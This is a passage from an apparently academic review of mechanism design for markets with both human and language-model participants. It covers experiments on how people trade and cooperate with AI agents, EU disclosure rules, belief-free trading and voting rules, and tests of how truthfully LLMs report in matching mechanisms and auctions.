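Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran a much larger online experiment with 3,552 people. Of these, 2,905 played five short games, and the other 647 tried to tell human decisions from those made by ChatGPT. The experiment used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which always decided on behalf of a participant, who received the resulting payoff.

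In the conditions with disclosure, people made two decisions in each game, one in case the other participant decided and one in case ChatGPT did. They got no feedback between games, so the model's actual play couldn't influence them, and the differences come from what they were told. Answering both versions side by side may have encouraged some people to draw a distinction they would otherwise have ignored.

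People trusted and cooperated less when ChatGPT made the decisions. In the trust game, a player can send money that triples on the way and hope the receiver returns some of it. The share who sent money fell from 74% to 62%. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%, and average offers in the ultimatum game fell from 4.81 to 4.53 out of 10. Previous experience with ChatGPT didn't significantly reduce the losses that these reactions caused.

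The stag hunt game helps explain why people held back. Two players who both cooperate get 8 each, and two who both defect get 4 each. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. Someone who expects cooperation with probability p earns 1 + 7p on average by cooperating and 4 + p by defecting, so even a selfish player should cooperate if p is above one half. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. Yet cooperation fell from 76% to 70%, which suggests that some people doubted that ChatGPT would cooperate, although it always did.

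When people knew only that the other player might have delegated the decision to ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they expected others to delegate often. People delegated 38% of their own decisions when the other player would know, and 41% when the other player would not. A disclosure rule can therefore change the share of model participants in a mechanism as well as how people react to them.

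### One pattern or several?

One simple explanation is that people treat a model as a calculating opponent and feel they owe it less consideration. This fits the lower guesses against chatbots that Barak and Costa-Gomes found, the lower prices under the optimiser label, and the smaller offers to GPT-5.4.

But that explanation doesn't fit the coordination game that Dvorak and colleagues included. Two players each chose one of five planets and earned more if they matched. A calculating partner should be good at finding the obvious choice, and nobody gains by being selfish. Yet the share of people who picked the most popular planet fell from 69% to 60% when ChatGPT was the partner. They seem to have expected ChatGPT to be unpredictable, and in this game they were right, because it rarely chose the popular planet. The explanation also doesn't fit the all-pay auction, where the plain label "an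 AI" had no detectable effect.

Two separate changes explain the results better than a single one. People expect a model to act differently from a person, and what they expect varies from game to game. They also care less about what a model receives, though this can change when they think of the person behind it. Behavior in guessing games and contests depends mainly on expectations, while behavior in bargaining depends on both.

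The results for offers agree best across experiments. In both the Osaka bargaining game and the British ultimatum game, people offered a model about 3% less of the total, even when a person received the agent's earnings and although the models were three years apart. Refusals are less consistent. Dvorak and colleagues found that people demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person (4.17 against 4.12 out of 10), even though a person stood to gain. In Osaka, people became more accepting when a person might benefit. The cost of delay and the model's steady offers of 40 may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this. A designer could start from a reduction of about 3% in people's opening offers, but should measure refusals in the mechanism itself.

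### What the law requires people to know

In the European Union, designers can no longer freely choose whether to mention AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers, the organisations that supply AI systems under their own name, to design them so that people know they are interacting with an AI. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, left this date unchanged (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*). Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million (Feleppa, 2026, *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza*).

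The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the duty to agents that negotiate or conclude contracts with people. The duty covers only direct interaction, meaning a two-way exchange, so a model that only submits a sealed bid to a platform may well fall outside it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

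Where the duty applies, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI, so a notice that the opponent "may be a person or an AI" would probably not satisfy it. Designers therefore can't keep people uncertain to preserve cooperation, although this worked in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues. Systems built and used solely for scientific research are exempt, so a laboratory can still run a condition without disclosure, but a company testing a commercial agent on real customers generally can't.

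Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if that is obvious, but the European Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. Ferraz and Houf argue that descriptions can matter even when people recognise a machine, since 90% of those who faced a network correctly guessed that they had faced an AI. However, 67% of those who faced a person guessed the same, so most of that apparent recognition was probably a habit of guessing "AI".

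The Act gives little guidance on how to describe the AI. The Commission gives "You are interacting with an AI system" as an example of suitable wording and rejects vague terms such as "assistant" on their own. It doesn't require a description of the system's skill, training objective or record. "An AI" and "an AI trained to play optimally" therefore both seem to comply if true, but only the second measurably lowered prices in the all-pay auction.

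Under the guidelines, an agent should also disclose whom it acts for. If the Osaka result carries over, this disclosure could make people more willing to accept the agent's offers. But the beneficiaries in Osaka were fellow participants, and people may feel less concern for a large company.

### Should designers use descriptions to steer play?

The best argument for steering is that a true description can correct a harmful mistake. Some people in the stag hunt did not cooperate with a partner that always cooperated, and telling them how the partner behaved would have given even the selfish ones a reason to cooperate. Dvorak and colleagues recommend supporting disclosure with measures that build trust, such as independent testing. Ferraz and Houf add that wording affects behaviour whether or not the designer intends it, so the designer may as well choose it carefully.

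The same influence can work against participants. If the organiser of an all-pay auction keeps the bids, it earns more when people think they may be facing a human. An accurate description can also mislead. Ferraz and Houf's optimiser earned more than the imitator on average, but its median result was a loss of 85 points, not much better than the imitator's loss of 102. Many readers of the description "trained to play optimally" would probably have expected a stronger opponent.

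Steering can also improve one outcome while harming another. The optimiser label lowered prices, but it also made it 4.6 percentage points less likely that both players finished with a profit. Two people sometimes settled into taking turns to win cheaply, and the label may have discouraged this.

Correcting participants' false beliefs seems much easier to justify than creating useful ones. A designer who wants to tell participants more than that they face "an AI" could report what the current model has done, such as how often it cooperated in recent tests, and update the statement whenever the model changes. The designer should first test this wording against the plain label, using the same model, and measure participants' earnings as well as the price.

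## Choosing rules that do not depend on beliefs about opponents

Better wording can correct some false beliefs about models, but a designer can also choose a rule under which those beliefs matter less. Under a *belief-free rule*, such as the second-price auction with private values, a participant's best action does not depend on beliefs about the others. For many problems, belief-free rules achieve less than a rule fitted to participants' actual behaviour, as long as that behaviour stays the same. A trade between one buyer and one seller shows how much a designer gives up and what protection they gain.

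### One trade under two rules

A seller will sell an object at any price above a cost c, and a buyer will pay any price below a value v. Each knows only their own number, and the two numbers are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A trade creates a gain of v − c, and the price only determines how the buyer and seller split it.

Value exceeds cost by t with probability density 1 − t. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or about 0.167.

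In a split-the-difference double auction, the buyer and seller simultaneously submit a bid and an ask, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. A lower bid or a higher ask improves the price for the side that makes it but risks losing the trade. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) describes an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found in 1983. A buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c asks 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade when v is at least c + 1/4. The average gain is the integral of t(1 − t) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 0.141.

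The designer could instead post a price of 1/2 and let each side say yes or no. They trade when v is above 1/2 and c is below it, which happens a quarter of the time. In those cases v averages 3/4 and c averages 1/4, so the average gain from a trade is 1/2, and the average gain over all cases is 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. The double auction's average gain is an eighth higher than this if both sides play its equilibrium.

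Now suppose a model takes the seller's place and asks c/2 + 1/2, halfway between its cost and the highest possible value. This behaviour is invented, but the mistake is a plausible one. A seller making a take-it-or-leave-it offer to this buyer should name exactly that price, so a model that applied the textbook formula for a monopolist to the wrong game would ask for it. If the buyer keeps bidding 2v/3 + 1/12, the gains follow in four steps:

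- The bid reaches the ask when 2v/3 + 1/12 ≥ c/2 + 1/2, which rearranges to c ≤ 4v/3 − 5/6.
- This leaves no room for trade unless v is above 5/8. Let x = v − 5/8, so that x runs from 0 to 3/8 and the highest cost that still trades is 4x/3.
- For a given x, integrating v − c over costs from 0 to 4x/3 gives 5x/6 + 4x²/9.
- Integrating that over x from 0 to 3/8 gives 15/256 + 2/256 = 17/256, or about 0.066.

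The double auction now yields about half as much as the posted price. The posted price still yields 0.125, because a seller who accepts any price above cost does so regardless of the formula it would have used to set an ask.

So far this is only a composition effect. If buyers learned how the model sets its asking prices, their best response would be to bid 2v/3 + 1/6, and the gains would recover to 0.102. Buyers who wrongly expected a model to accept a low price might lower their bids further. If they bid 1/12 below the equilibrium, the gains would fall to 0.034.

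The table also includes two cases from Crawford's paper, one in which both traders reason at level 1 and one in which both reason at level 2. The levels start from a level-0 trader who names a random number.

| Who trades | Double auction | Posted price of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two equilibrium players | 0.141 | 0.125 |
| Two level-1 players | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| Two level-2 players | About 0.15 | 0.125 |
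| Equilibrium buyer, model seller | 0.066 | 0.125 |
| Buyer who knows how the model asks | 0.102 | 0.125 |
| Buyer who shades by a further 1/12 | 0.034 | 0.125 |

### The limits of dominant strategies

A posted price gives both traders a dominant strategy. Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, cite Hagerty and Rogerson's proof that posted prices are the only dominant-strategy rules for this problem if trade is voluntary and nobody outside adds or removes money. The price may be random, but it can't depend on what either trader reports.

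The designer still needs data on values and costs to choose the price, but no data on strategic behaviour. In the example, a price of p yields expected gains of p(1 − p)/2. A price of 0.4 yields 0.12, and even a badly chosen price of 0.2 yields 0.08, which is more than the double auction yields with the model seller. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proves more generally that when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, some fixed price achieves at least half of the possible gains.

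Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule, even one without dominant strategies, secures every worthwhile trade in equilibrium if the ranges of buyers' values and sellers' costs overlap, trade is voluntary and nobody subsidises it. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, treats this as a basic obstacle in negotiations such as mergers and labour contracts.

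Honest reporting requires a subsidy if every worthwhile trade is to go ahead. The simplest way to keep the buyer honest is to charge them the seller's reported cost, so that their own report affects only whether they trade. The seller likewise has to receive the buyer's reported value. Every trade then needs a subsidy of v − c, which averages 1/6, as much as the trades create. No other payment scheme lowers that average, but skipping trades with small gaps does. In the example, the subsidy falls to zero once the rule skips every gap below 1/4. The double auction's equilibrium skips the same trades, so no unsubsidised rule can beat its average gain of 9/64 if both traders play an equilibrium.

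The limit on dominant strategies is stricter for collective decisions. Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that if a vote can have three or more outcomes and voters may rank them in any order, only a dictatorship gives every voter a dominant strategy. Under any other rule, some voters will sometimes want to misreport their rankings, and whether misreporting helps them depends on how the others vote. Redesigning the ballot does not remove this problem for a committee that includes models.

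Some rules outside the scope of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem give people a dominant strategy. Majority voting does so when there are only two options. Deferred acceptance does so for students because each student cares only about their own place, which rules out most of the rankings of outcomes that the theorem allows.

Where a dominant-strategy rule exists, it protects against the effects of many of the differences between people and models described in earlier sections. Depth of reasoning doesn't matter, and neither does the belief that a model is brilliant, naive or cooperative. The rule stops protecting against these differences if participants don't recognise the dominant strategy or if several of them collude. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) lists failure to recognise the dominant strategy among the known problems with human participants. The rule also doesn't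 protect against changes in what people want. Someone who would rather lose a good deal than let a machine profit will refuse a favourable posted price, whatever they believe about their opponents.

### Rules that work for every belief

In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris studied what a designer can achieve if a rule has to work whatever participants believe about one another's private information, about one another's beliefs, and so on. For a broad class of problems, they found that a rule can do this exactly when honesty is an *ex post equilibrium*, meaning that nobody would regret an honest report after learning everyone else's information, as long as the others were honest too. The class includes rules that assign one definite outcome to each combination of private information, and problems in which the designer can use payments freely. The equivalence can fail when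 payments have to balance.

With private values, other people's information affects a participant only through what those people report. So if no participant could regret reporting honestly, honest reporting is a dominant strategy, and requiring robustness gives the same rules as above.

With common values, the two requirements differ. In the equilibrium of the earlier two-number auction, where both bidders bid twice their own number, the winner never loses money and the loser could have won only by overpaying. Neither would want to change their bid after learning both numbers, so neither needs a belief about how likely each number is. But the same bid can lose money against a rival who bids naively. An ex post rule therefore still works when people and models have different beliefs about each other's information, but it may fail when they differ in how they use information to bid.

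Some designers also require every equilibrium to lead to the right outcome. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) shows how demanding this is, using the case of an organiser who wants to give a prize to whoever would use it best. Participants know their own merits and those of the people they are connected to. Everyone benefits from a good choice, but each also wants the prize. A rule that finds the best recipient whatever people believe exists only if at least two participants are connected to everyone else. It compares their reports and destroys part of the prize when they disagree. If honesty only has to be an ex post equilibrium, it is enough for every participant to be connected to someone else.

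### Rules that need one layer of beliefs

Börgers and Li propose a compromise for cases where dominant-strategy rules give up too much. They call a mechanism *strategically simple* if participants can find their best action from a belief about what the others want and certainty that the others are rational, without needing beliefs about other people's beliefs. A rational participant here avoids any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

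The double auction fails this test because a seller's best ask depends on the bid they expect, which depends on the ask the buyer expects, and so on without end. Under a price cap, which passes the test, the seller names any price up to the cap or refuses to trade, and the buyer accepts or declines. The buyer has a dominant strategy, so the seller needs only to estimate what the object is worth to the buyer. Börgers and Li prove that in every strategically simple rule for this problem, one side proposes a price from a permitted set and the other accepts or declines.

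A price cap allows every trade that a posted price at the same level would, and it can allow more. Suppose the cap is 1/2 and a seller with a cost of 0.1 thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.6. The seller's best price is 0.35, so a buyer with a value of 0.4 would buy the object, but would not at a posted price of 1/2.

In the main example, a seller with correct beliefs would never choose a price below 1/2, so the cap adds nothing and the gains stay at 0.125. But a seller's mistaken beliefs about the buyer can't lower the gains below 0.125. The formula used by the model seller that lowered the gains so much in the double auction would give a price of c/2 + 1/2, which the cap would reduce to 1/2. Even without a cap, this formula would give average gains of 0.125, because a buyer who can only accept or decline has no reason to shade.

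This approach helps more with voting. If one member of a committee shortlists two options and the rest choose between them by majority, only the member who makes the shortlist needs a belief about the others' preferences. For two voters and three options, Börgers and Li also find a strategically simple rule that treats both voters alike, which no dominant-strategy rule does. Under this rule, voters can back an option weakly or strongly, and two strong votes for different options lead to a default. The rule lets voters compromise, but a voter who exaggerates can cause a default that both like less than another option.

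Strategic simplicity suits mixed populations because a seller doesn't have to know whether a buyer reasons at level 1 or level 7. But the seller must trust that the buyer will accept any profitable price. In experiments, people refused poor offers from an AI more often than from a person, which suggests that this trust may be misplaced when the seller is a model. A designer who uses a strategically simple rule for negotiations should measure refusals even if they measure no other strategic behaviour.

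### Rules that work at several depths of reasoning

Level-k mechanism design keeps the assumption that participants choose sensibly given their beliefs, but lets those beliefs be wrong in a specific way. In *Level-k Mechanism Design*, de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2016) require a rule to produce the intended outcome for every combination of reasoning levels from 1 up to some maximum. They prove that shallow reasoning makes no new outcomes possible if the maximum is at least 2 and the rule has to produce one definite outcome in each case.

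They argue that the rule must satisfy the standard condition for equilibrium design, *Bayesian incentive compatibility*, which means that honesty is best on average if everyone else is honest. Suppose instead that a seller with a cost of 0.2 would gain, on average, from the outcome that the rule intends for a cost of 0.4. A level-2 seller with a cost of 0.2 believes that the buyer is at level 1, and the rule has to deliver its intended outcomes for that pairing too. The seller can therefore expect to get the outcome meant for a cost of 0.4 by acting as a seller with that cost would, so they do it and the rule fails.

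The result doesn't depend on the maximum level, so the designer doesn't need to know how deeply the most sophisticated participant reasons. This helps with mixed populations, because researchers are still measuring how deeply language models can reason. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses games built to identify levels up to 10. *Continuous level-k mechanism design* (de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2023) finds that level-k rules can also tolerate small errors in the designer's model of the participants with almost no extra conditions, whereas equilibrium design becomes very demanding.

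The approach covers differences in depth of reasoning but not every difference between people and models. The designer does not try to control level-0 play, and the two chatbots that students faced in the guessing game played like average level-0 players. The approach also does not cover people who expect models to cooperate, because no level of reasoning produces that belief.

Shallow reasoning doesn't generally remove the limit on efficient trade either. Rubbini shows that Myerson and Satterthwaite's result holds under a broad class of theories in which participants' expectations may be wrong. The exceptions are theories such as cursed equilibrium, in which people may not notice that they could gain by imitating someone with a different value. But in *Mechanism design with level-k types*, Kneeland finds that fully efficient trade is possible between level-k traders. As Crawford explains,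 Kneeland lets traders report their level of reasoning as well as their value, lets the rule treat levels differently, and accepts more than one outcome for the same values. Designers who need a predictable price would probably find the last condition hard to accept.

Crawford shows that if the designer can't observe traders' levels and wants honesty to be optimal for all of them, only a posted price works for almost all distributions of values. The evenly spread values in the main example are an exception. There, a designer can ask the traders to report v and c truthfully and have them trade at (v + c)/3 + 1/6 whenever v is at least c + 1/4. A level-1 trader expects random reports between 0 and 1, and honest reports have the same distribution, so honesty is optimal at every level above 0 and the gains are 9/64. With other distributions, honest reports differ from random ones, and traders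 at different levels want to report differently.

### Rules fitted to one population

In Bayesian design, the designer estimates how values are distributed, predicts how participants will play, and picks the rule with the best expected result. The prediction is usually an equilibrium, but it can also come from behaviour in experiments.

Crawford shows how much such fitting can gain. Level-2 traders overestimate how hard their opponents will bargain, so they shade less than equilibrium players do and make more trades. A designer who knows that both traders are at level 2 can use the double auction, which yields gains of about 0.15, more than any unsubsidised rule could achieve in equilibrium. Level-1 traders shade too much, so for them the designer could forbid bids above 3/4 and asks below 1/4. If they then expect their opponents' offers to be random within the permitted range, they bid exactly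 as in equilibrium, and the gains rise from 0.083 to 0.141. Crawford knows of no evidence that traders adjust their expectations in this way, so a designer would have to test whether they do.

Such a rule uses people's mistakes to help them. It stops working when the mistakes change, and a model's mistakes can change with an update.

| Kind of rule | Beliefs a participant needs | Differences it covers | Differences it leaves out |
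|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy | None | Depth of reasoning; any belief about opponents | Unrecognised dominant strategies; collusion; changed preferences |
| Robust (ex post) | That others are honest | Any belief about others' information | Opponents who misuse their information |
| Strategically simple | What others want, and that they are rational | Beliefs about others' beliefs | Refusals on principle |
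| Level-k | Those of a level-k player | Any mix of levels from 1 up | Level-0 play; expected cooperation |
| Bayesian | Those of the measured population | None beyond what the designer measured | New models; new beliefs |

### Preparing for an unknown share of models

A designer who doesn't know how many models will take part could choose the rule whose worst result is best. In the trading example, let s be the share of sellers who are models asking c/2 + 1/2, and let buyers keep their equilibrium bids. The double auction then yields (36 − 19s)/256 and the posted price yields 32/256. The two yields are equal at s = 4/19, or about 21%. A designer who cares only about the worst case should post a price if they can't rule out a larger share.

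That standard is strict, because it ignores how likely each share is. A designer could instead minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from whichever rule would have been better with hindsight. The posted price's largest regret is 4/256, which occurs when there are no models. If the share could be as high as S, the double auction's largest regret is (19S − 4)/256, so the double auction remains the better choice until S reaches 8/19, or about 42%.

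Both thresholds assume that the designer knows what prices the models will ask. If the models might set prices too high to ever trade, the worst-case threshold falls from 21% to 11%. The share of models also affects the buyers, who may change their bids when they hear that models are present. A worst-case analysis that varies only the share can therefore understate the risk. It should also vary the models' behaviour and the people's response, within limits that the evidence supports.

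*Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (Zhang and Zhou, 2026) studies a more general version of the problem, in which the designer knows how likely some of the participants' characteristics are, such as their values, but has only a list of possibilities for others, such as their beliefs. A rule that ignores the characteristics whose likelihoods are unknown is the best worst-case choice if two conditions hold. First, participants who share the same known characteristics must find the same misreport most tempting. Second, the range of possible preferences must be rich enough to include one that combines all of their temptations. In votes between two options, under some further conditions, this justifies dominant-strategy rules such as majority voting.

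Zhang and Zhou also prove a partial converse. When the unknown characteristic changes which misreport is most tempting, the designer can sometimes do better with a rule that leads participants to reveal that characteristic. For a mixed population, this suggests using a single rule when people and models have similar reasons to misreport, and possibly treating them differently when they don't. But in their theory participants always choose what is best for them, so it doesn't cover models like GPT-4o that bid below their value by mistake.

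### Separate rules for people and machines

A designer could use a different rule for each type of participant. Suppose a quarter of sellers are models of the kind in the example. Using the double auction for human sellers and the posted price for model sellers yields 0.137 on average, compared with 0.125 if everyone faces a posted price and 0.122 if everyone uses the double auction. The designer must be able to tell which sellers are models, just as tailoring rules to traders' levels in Crawford's analysis requires observing those levels.

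The designer therefore has to verify which participants are people, because participants have reasons to lie. A seller who plays the equilibrium expects to do at least as well in the double auction as at the posted price, and usually better. For example, a seller with a cost of zero expects to earn 0.281 in the double auction and 0.25 at the posted price. So the owner of a capable agent would gain by passing it off as a person. The EU's disclosure duty may not help, since it probably doesn't cover sealed bids.

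Imperfect verification can be good enough, at least for efficiency. In this example, separate rules are more efficient than a single posted price as long as fewer than 80% of the model sellers pass as people. If all of them pass, every seller is back in the double auction and separate rules no longer have an advantage.

A harder problem is that "person" and "machine" may be the wrong categories. Someone who types in whatever a chatbot recommends passes any identity check as a person but bids like a model. A current model that plays the equilibrium doesn't need the protection of a posted price. Separate rules would also give people a new reason to delegate or not, which would change the population the designer had measured. Sorting participants by how they have played would avoid some of these problems, but they might then play badly on purpose to qualify for a better rule.

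### When fitting behaviour is worth the risk

The strongest reason to keep fitting rules to behaviour is that belief-free rules lose something every time they are used, while the failures they guard against may never happen. In the trading example, the posted price loses 11% of the equilibrium gains in every year that the population behaves as expected. Sellers who choose a second-price auction for level-k bidders can have a similar loss, as in the examples by Crawford and colleagues. For votes among three or more options, designers who reject dictatorship have no dominant-strategy rule available.

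Whether a fitted rule is worth the risk depends on how much it gains when the estimate is right and how much it loses when the estimate is wrong. When buyers play the equilibrium, the double auction gains 4/256 over the posted price if the seller also plays the equilibrium and loses 15/256 if the seller is the model, so the designer should be at least 79% sure of an equilibrium seller before choosing it. If the traders are either both at level 2 or both at level 1, about 60% confidence in level 2 is enough. Human-only experiments might once have justified that much confidence, but they can't do so for a population that includes language models nobody has measured.

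Fitting makes most sense where the same participants return often and the platform knows which model versions they use and can change the rule quickly when results drift. A weekly procurement auction among registered suppliers might meet these conditions. A one-off sale open to any agent would not, nor would a yearly school match whose mistakes are hard to correct.

Designers can also limit the harm from a wrong estimate without giving up fitted rules. A platform could run the double auction for people and for model versions it has tested, and use a posted price for untested versions. A new version would start under the safer posted price and move to the fitted double auction only after the platform had measured how it trades.

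## Making truthful play easy to recognise for people and models

A strategy-proof rule makes beliefs about models irrelevant only if participants recognise that honesty is their best action, and many people don't. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026), 324 parents ranked seven imaginary schools, with £55 for anyone who got their favourite. Under deferred acceptance, where an honest ranking is a dominant strategy, only 26% of the parents ranked truthfully, as did 22% of students who did the same task.

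Most parents seem to have misreported on purpose, believing it would help. Misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain this, because 88% of participants passed a quiz on them. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test misreported more often. Parents also rarely made the most obvious mistake, which is to put another school first when a place at the favourite is guaranteed.

Designers should be wary of any single figure for how often people are truthful. Freer and colleagues list earlier experiments on deferred acceptance in which the rate of truthful play ranged from 16% to over 90%, depending on the design.

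### Deferred acceptance step by step

Suppose four students apply to four schools that each have one place. The priorities below come from an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, and the preferences are invented.

| Student | True preferences | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Y, X, W, Z | W | Amir, Bella, Carl, Dina |
| Bella | Y, W, X, Z | X | Bella, Amir, Carl, Dina |
| Carl | Y, W, X, Z | Y | Amir, Bella, Dina, Carl |
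| Dina | Y, X, Z, W | Z | Bella, Amir, Dina, Carl |

If everyone reports honestly, deferred acceptance takes four rounds:

- All four students apply to Y, which holds Amir and rejects the others.
- Bella and Carl apply to W, which holds Bella and rejects Carl. Dina applies to X, which holds Dina.
- Carl applies to X, where Carl has priority over Dina. X holds Carl and drops Dina.
- Dina applies to Z, which has a free place. Nobody is left without a school, so all the places become final.

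Carl has the lowest priority at Y and might think that listing it first wastes a choice. Under the Boston mechanism, he would be right. If he ranked honestly, he would end up at Z because W and X would already be full, while ranking W first would secure him a place there. Under deferred acceptance, ranking W first gains him nothing, because Bella still takes the place at W after Y rejects her. Ranking Z first to be safe would hurt him, because he would get Z and Dina would keep the place at X that he prefers.

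Many misreports are as harmless as ranking W first. In the experiment with parents, misreporting under deferred acceptance never benefited the parent who did it and rarely changed anyone's school. A designer who cares only about who goes where can tolerate a lot of misreporting, but the submitted rankings would be poor evidence of which schools families want.

### Truthful rankings from models

Deferred acceptance can leave students wanting to swap places. Suppose Ann prefers East but has top priority at West, while Ben prefers West but has top priority at East. Cal also applies to West and ranks above Ben there but below Ann. West holds Cal and rejects Ben. Ben then displaces Ann at East, and Ann displaces Cal at West. Ann and Ben each end up at the school the other wants, and Cal goes to a third school.

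Cal gained nothing by applying to West, but the application set off the whole chain. *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* finds such applications and cancels them, so that Ann gets East, Ben gets West and Cal is no worse off. However, this means the mechanism is no longer strategy-proof. With some preferences, a student who knows enough about the other students can gain by misreporting.

In an experiment reported in *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024), people nonetheless ranked more honestly under the adjusted version. Groups of five played repeatedly and knew one another's preferences and priorities. With 500 participants and preferences that gave nobody a reason to misreport, 44% were truthful under deferred acceptance and 67% under the adjusted version. With another 470 participants, some of whom could gain by misreporting under the adjusted version,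 the rates were about 55% and 70%. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that the adjusted version is so hard to manipulate that people fall back on honesty. Among the parents, however, the two rates were almost the same (26% and 29%), so it is still unclear even which mechanism leads people to rank more honestly.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino gave models the same kind of task in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026). They tested GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on five mechanisms in markets with five applicants and five places. They combined five sets of preferences with three stories, about jobs, high schools and nurseries, and ran 100 trials of each combination with each model. Every applicant knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable misreports easier to find.

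The rates below for deferred acceptance and its adjusted version come from the preferences under which participants in Cerrone and colleagues' study could sometimes gain by misreporting. In random serial dictatorship, applicants take turns in a random order, and each gets the best place left.

| Mechanism | Strategy-proof? | Truthful models | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
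| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 43–50% (Chen and Sönmez) |
| Boston | No | Far lower than the rest | 14–28% (Chen and Sönmez) |

The models were more truthful than Cerrone and colleagues' participants under both versions of deferred acceptance. The gap for the adjusted version may be understated, because Cerrone and colleagues found that people were less truthful when a priority that did them no good was removed automatically. The models faced automatic removal, whereas the participants used for comparison chose whether to give up the priority. The human rates for the last three mechanisms are only a rough guide because they come from experiments with different instructions.

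Strategy-proofness did not reliably predict how truthful the models were. Gemini 2.5 Flash was generally less truthful under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, than under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance, which isn't. GPT-5.2 was generally more truthful under top trading cycles. The simplicity of a procedure may matter as much as whether it is strategy-proof, since both models were almost perfectly truthful under random serial dictatorship, the easiest of the five procedures to follow.

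Some of this truthful play probably comes from memory. The models sometimes named the mechanism and its dominant strategy in their explanations, although the prompts mentioned neither. A designer with a new strategy-proof rule can't count on models recognising it. GPT-5.2 also misreported more often in the story about jobs than in those about schools, although the underlying problem was the same.

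Models that misreported under the Boston mechanism often got a better place than if they had reported truthfully, whereas misreporting under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance often left them worse off. A designer who relies on participants not noticing a profitable misreport should expect models to notice more often than people do, at least when the opportunity is as visible as it is under the Boston mechanism.

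### A sealed bid and a rising clock

Li (2017) proposed a stricter condition than strategy-proofness. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, at any point where a participant could first depart from truthful play, the worst result of staying truthful is at least as good as the best result of departing.

The sealed second-price auction fails this test. A bidder who values the object at $20 and bids $20 may lose the auction and gain nothing. Bidding $25 against rivals who bid almost nothing would gain the same bidder nearly $20. So the best result of overbidding is better than the worst result of bidding truthfully. To see that overbidding is still a mistake, the bidder has to compare the two bids for each possible set of rival bids.

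In a clock auction, the price rises from zero and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay. The last one left wins and pays the price at which the previous bidder dropped out. A bidder who values the item at $20 gains nothing by leaving at $12 and can't lose by staying with a plan to leave at $20. Once the price reaches $20, staying longer can't bring a gain. The bidder can therefore decide when to leave without thinking about the rivals.

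Zhu and colleagues compared the two formats with four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open model Gemma 3 27B. They chose models that could follow the rules but still made mistakes. Each auction had three bidders with values between $0 and $49, and bidders in the clock format could not see when rivals left.

They also tried adding a short text, called a *payoff tree*, to the rules of the sealed auction. It explains that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, that the other bidders pay nothing, and that a bid decides only whether the bidder wins, not the price. The table shows the average bid minus the bidder's value.

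| Model | Sealed bid | Sealed bid with payoff tree | Rising clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | No clear change | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$0.5 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.9 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$2.3 | −$0.3 |
| Average | −$2.7 | −$1.1 | −$0.5 |

The clock helped all four models, even though they mostly underbid and people mostly overbid. The payoff tree helped Gemini 2.0 Flash more than the clock did. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in averages like these, but the typical size of the errors also fell. With the payoff tree, the average distance between bid and value fell from $3.20 to $1.29 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from $2.02 to $1.11 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

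People also bid better with a clock, though perhaps not for the reason the theory gives. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) that tested the features of a clock auction separately. Seeing the price rise and learning when rivals dropped out both improved people's bids. Deciding as the price rose, instead of submitting a bid beforehand, added no significant improvement. A designer might therefore get much of the benefit for people by keeping sealed bids and displaying the auction as a clock.

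This shortcut is less reliable for models. When Zhu and colleagues kept the sealed bid but described the auction in terms of a clock, Gemma 3 27B bid much better and Gemini 2.0 Flash bid much worse. The models did better on average with a real clock, which also worked when they weren't told when rivals left.

### Asking for one choice at a time

Deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version in general, but it has one when the schools' priorities are similar enough. The four-student example meets this condition because Amir and Bella have priority over Carl and Dina at every school.

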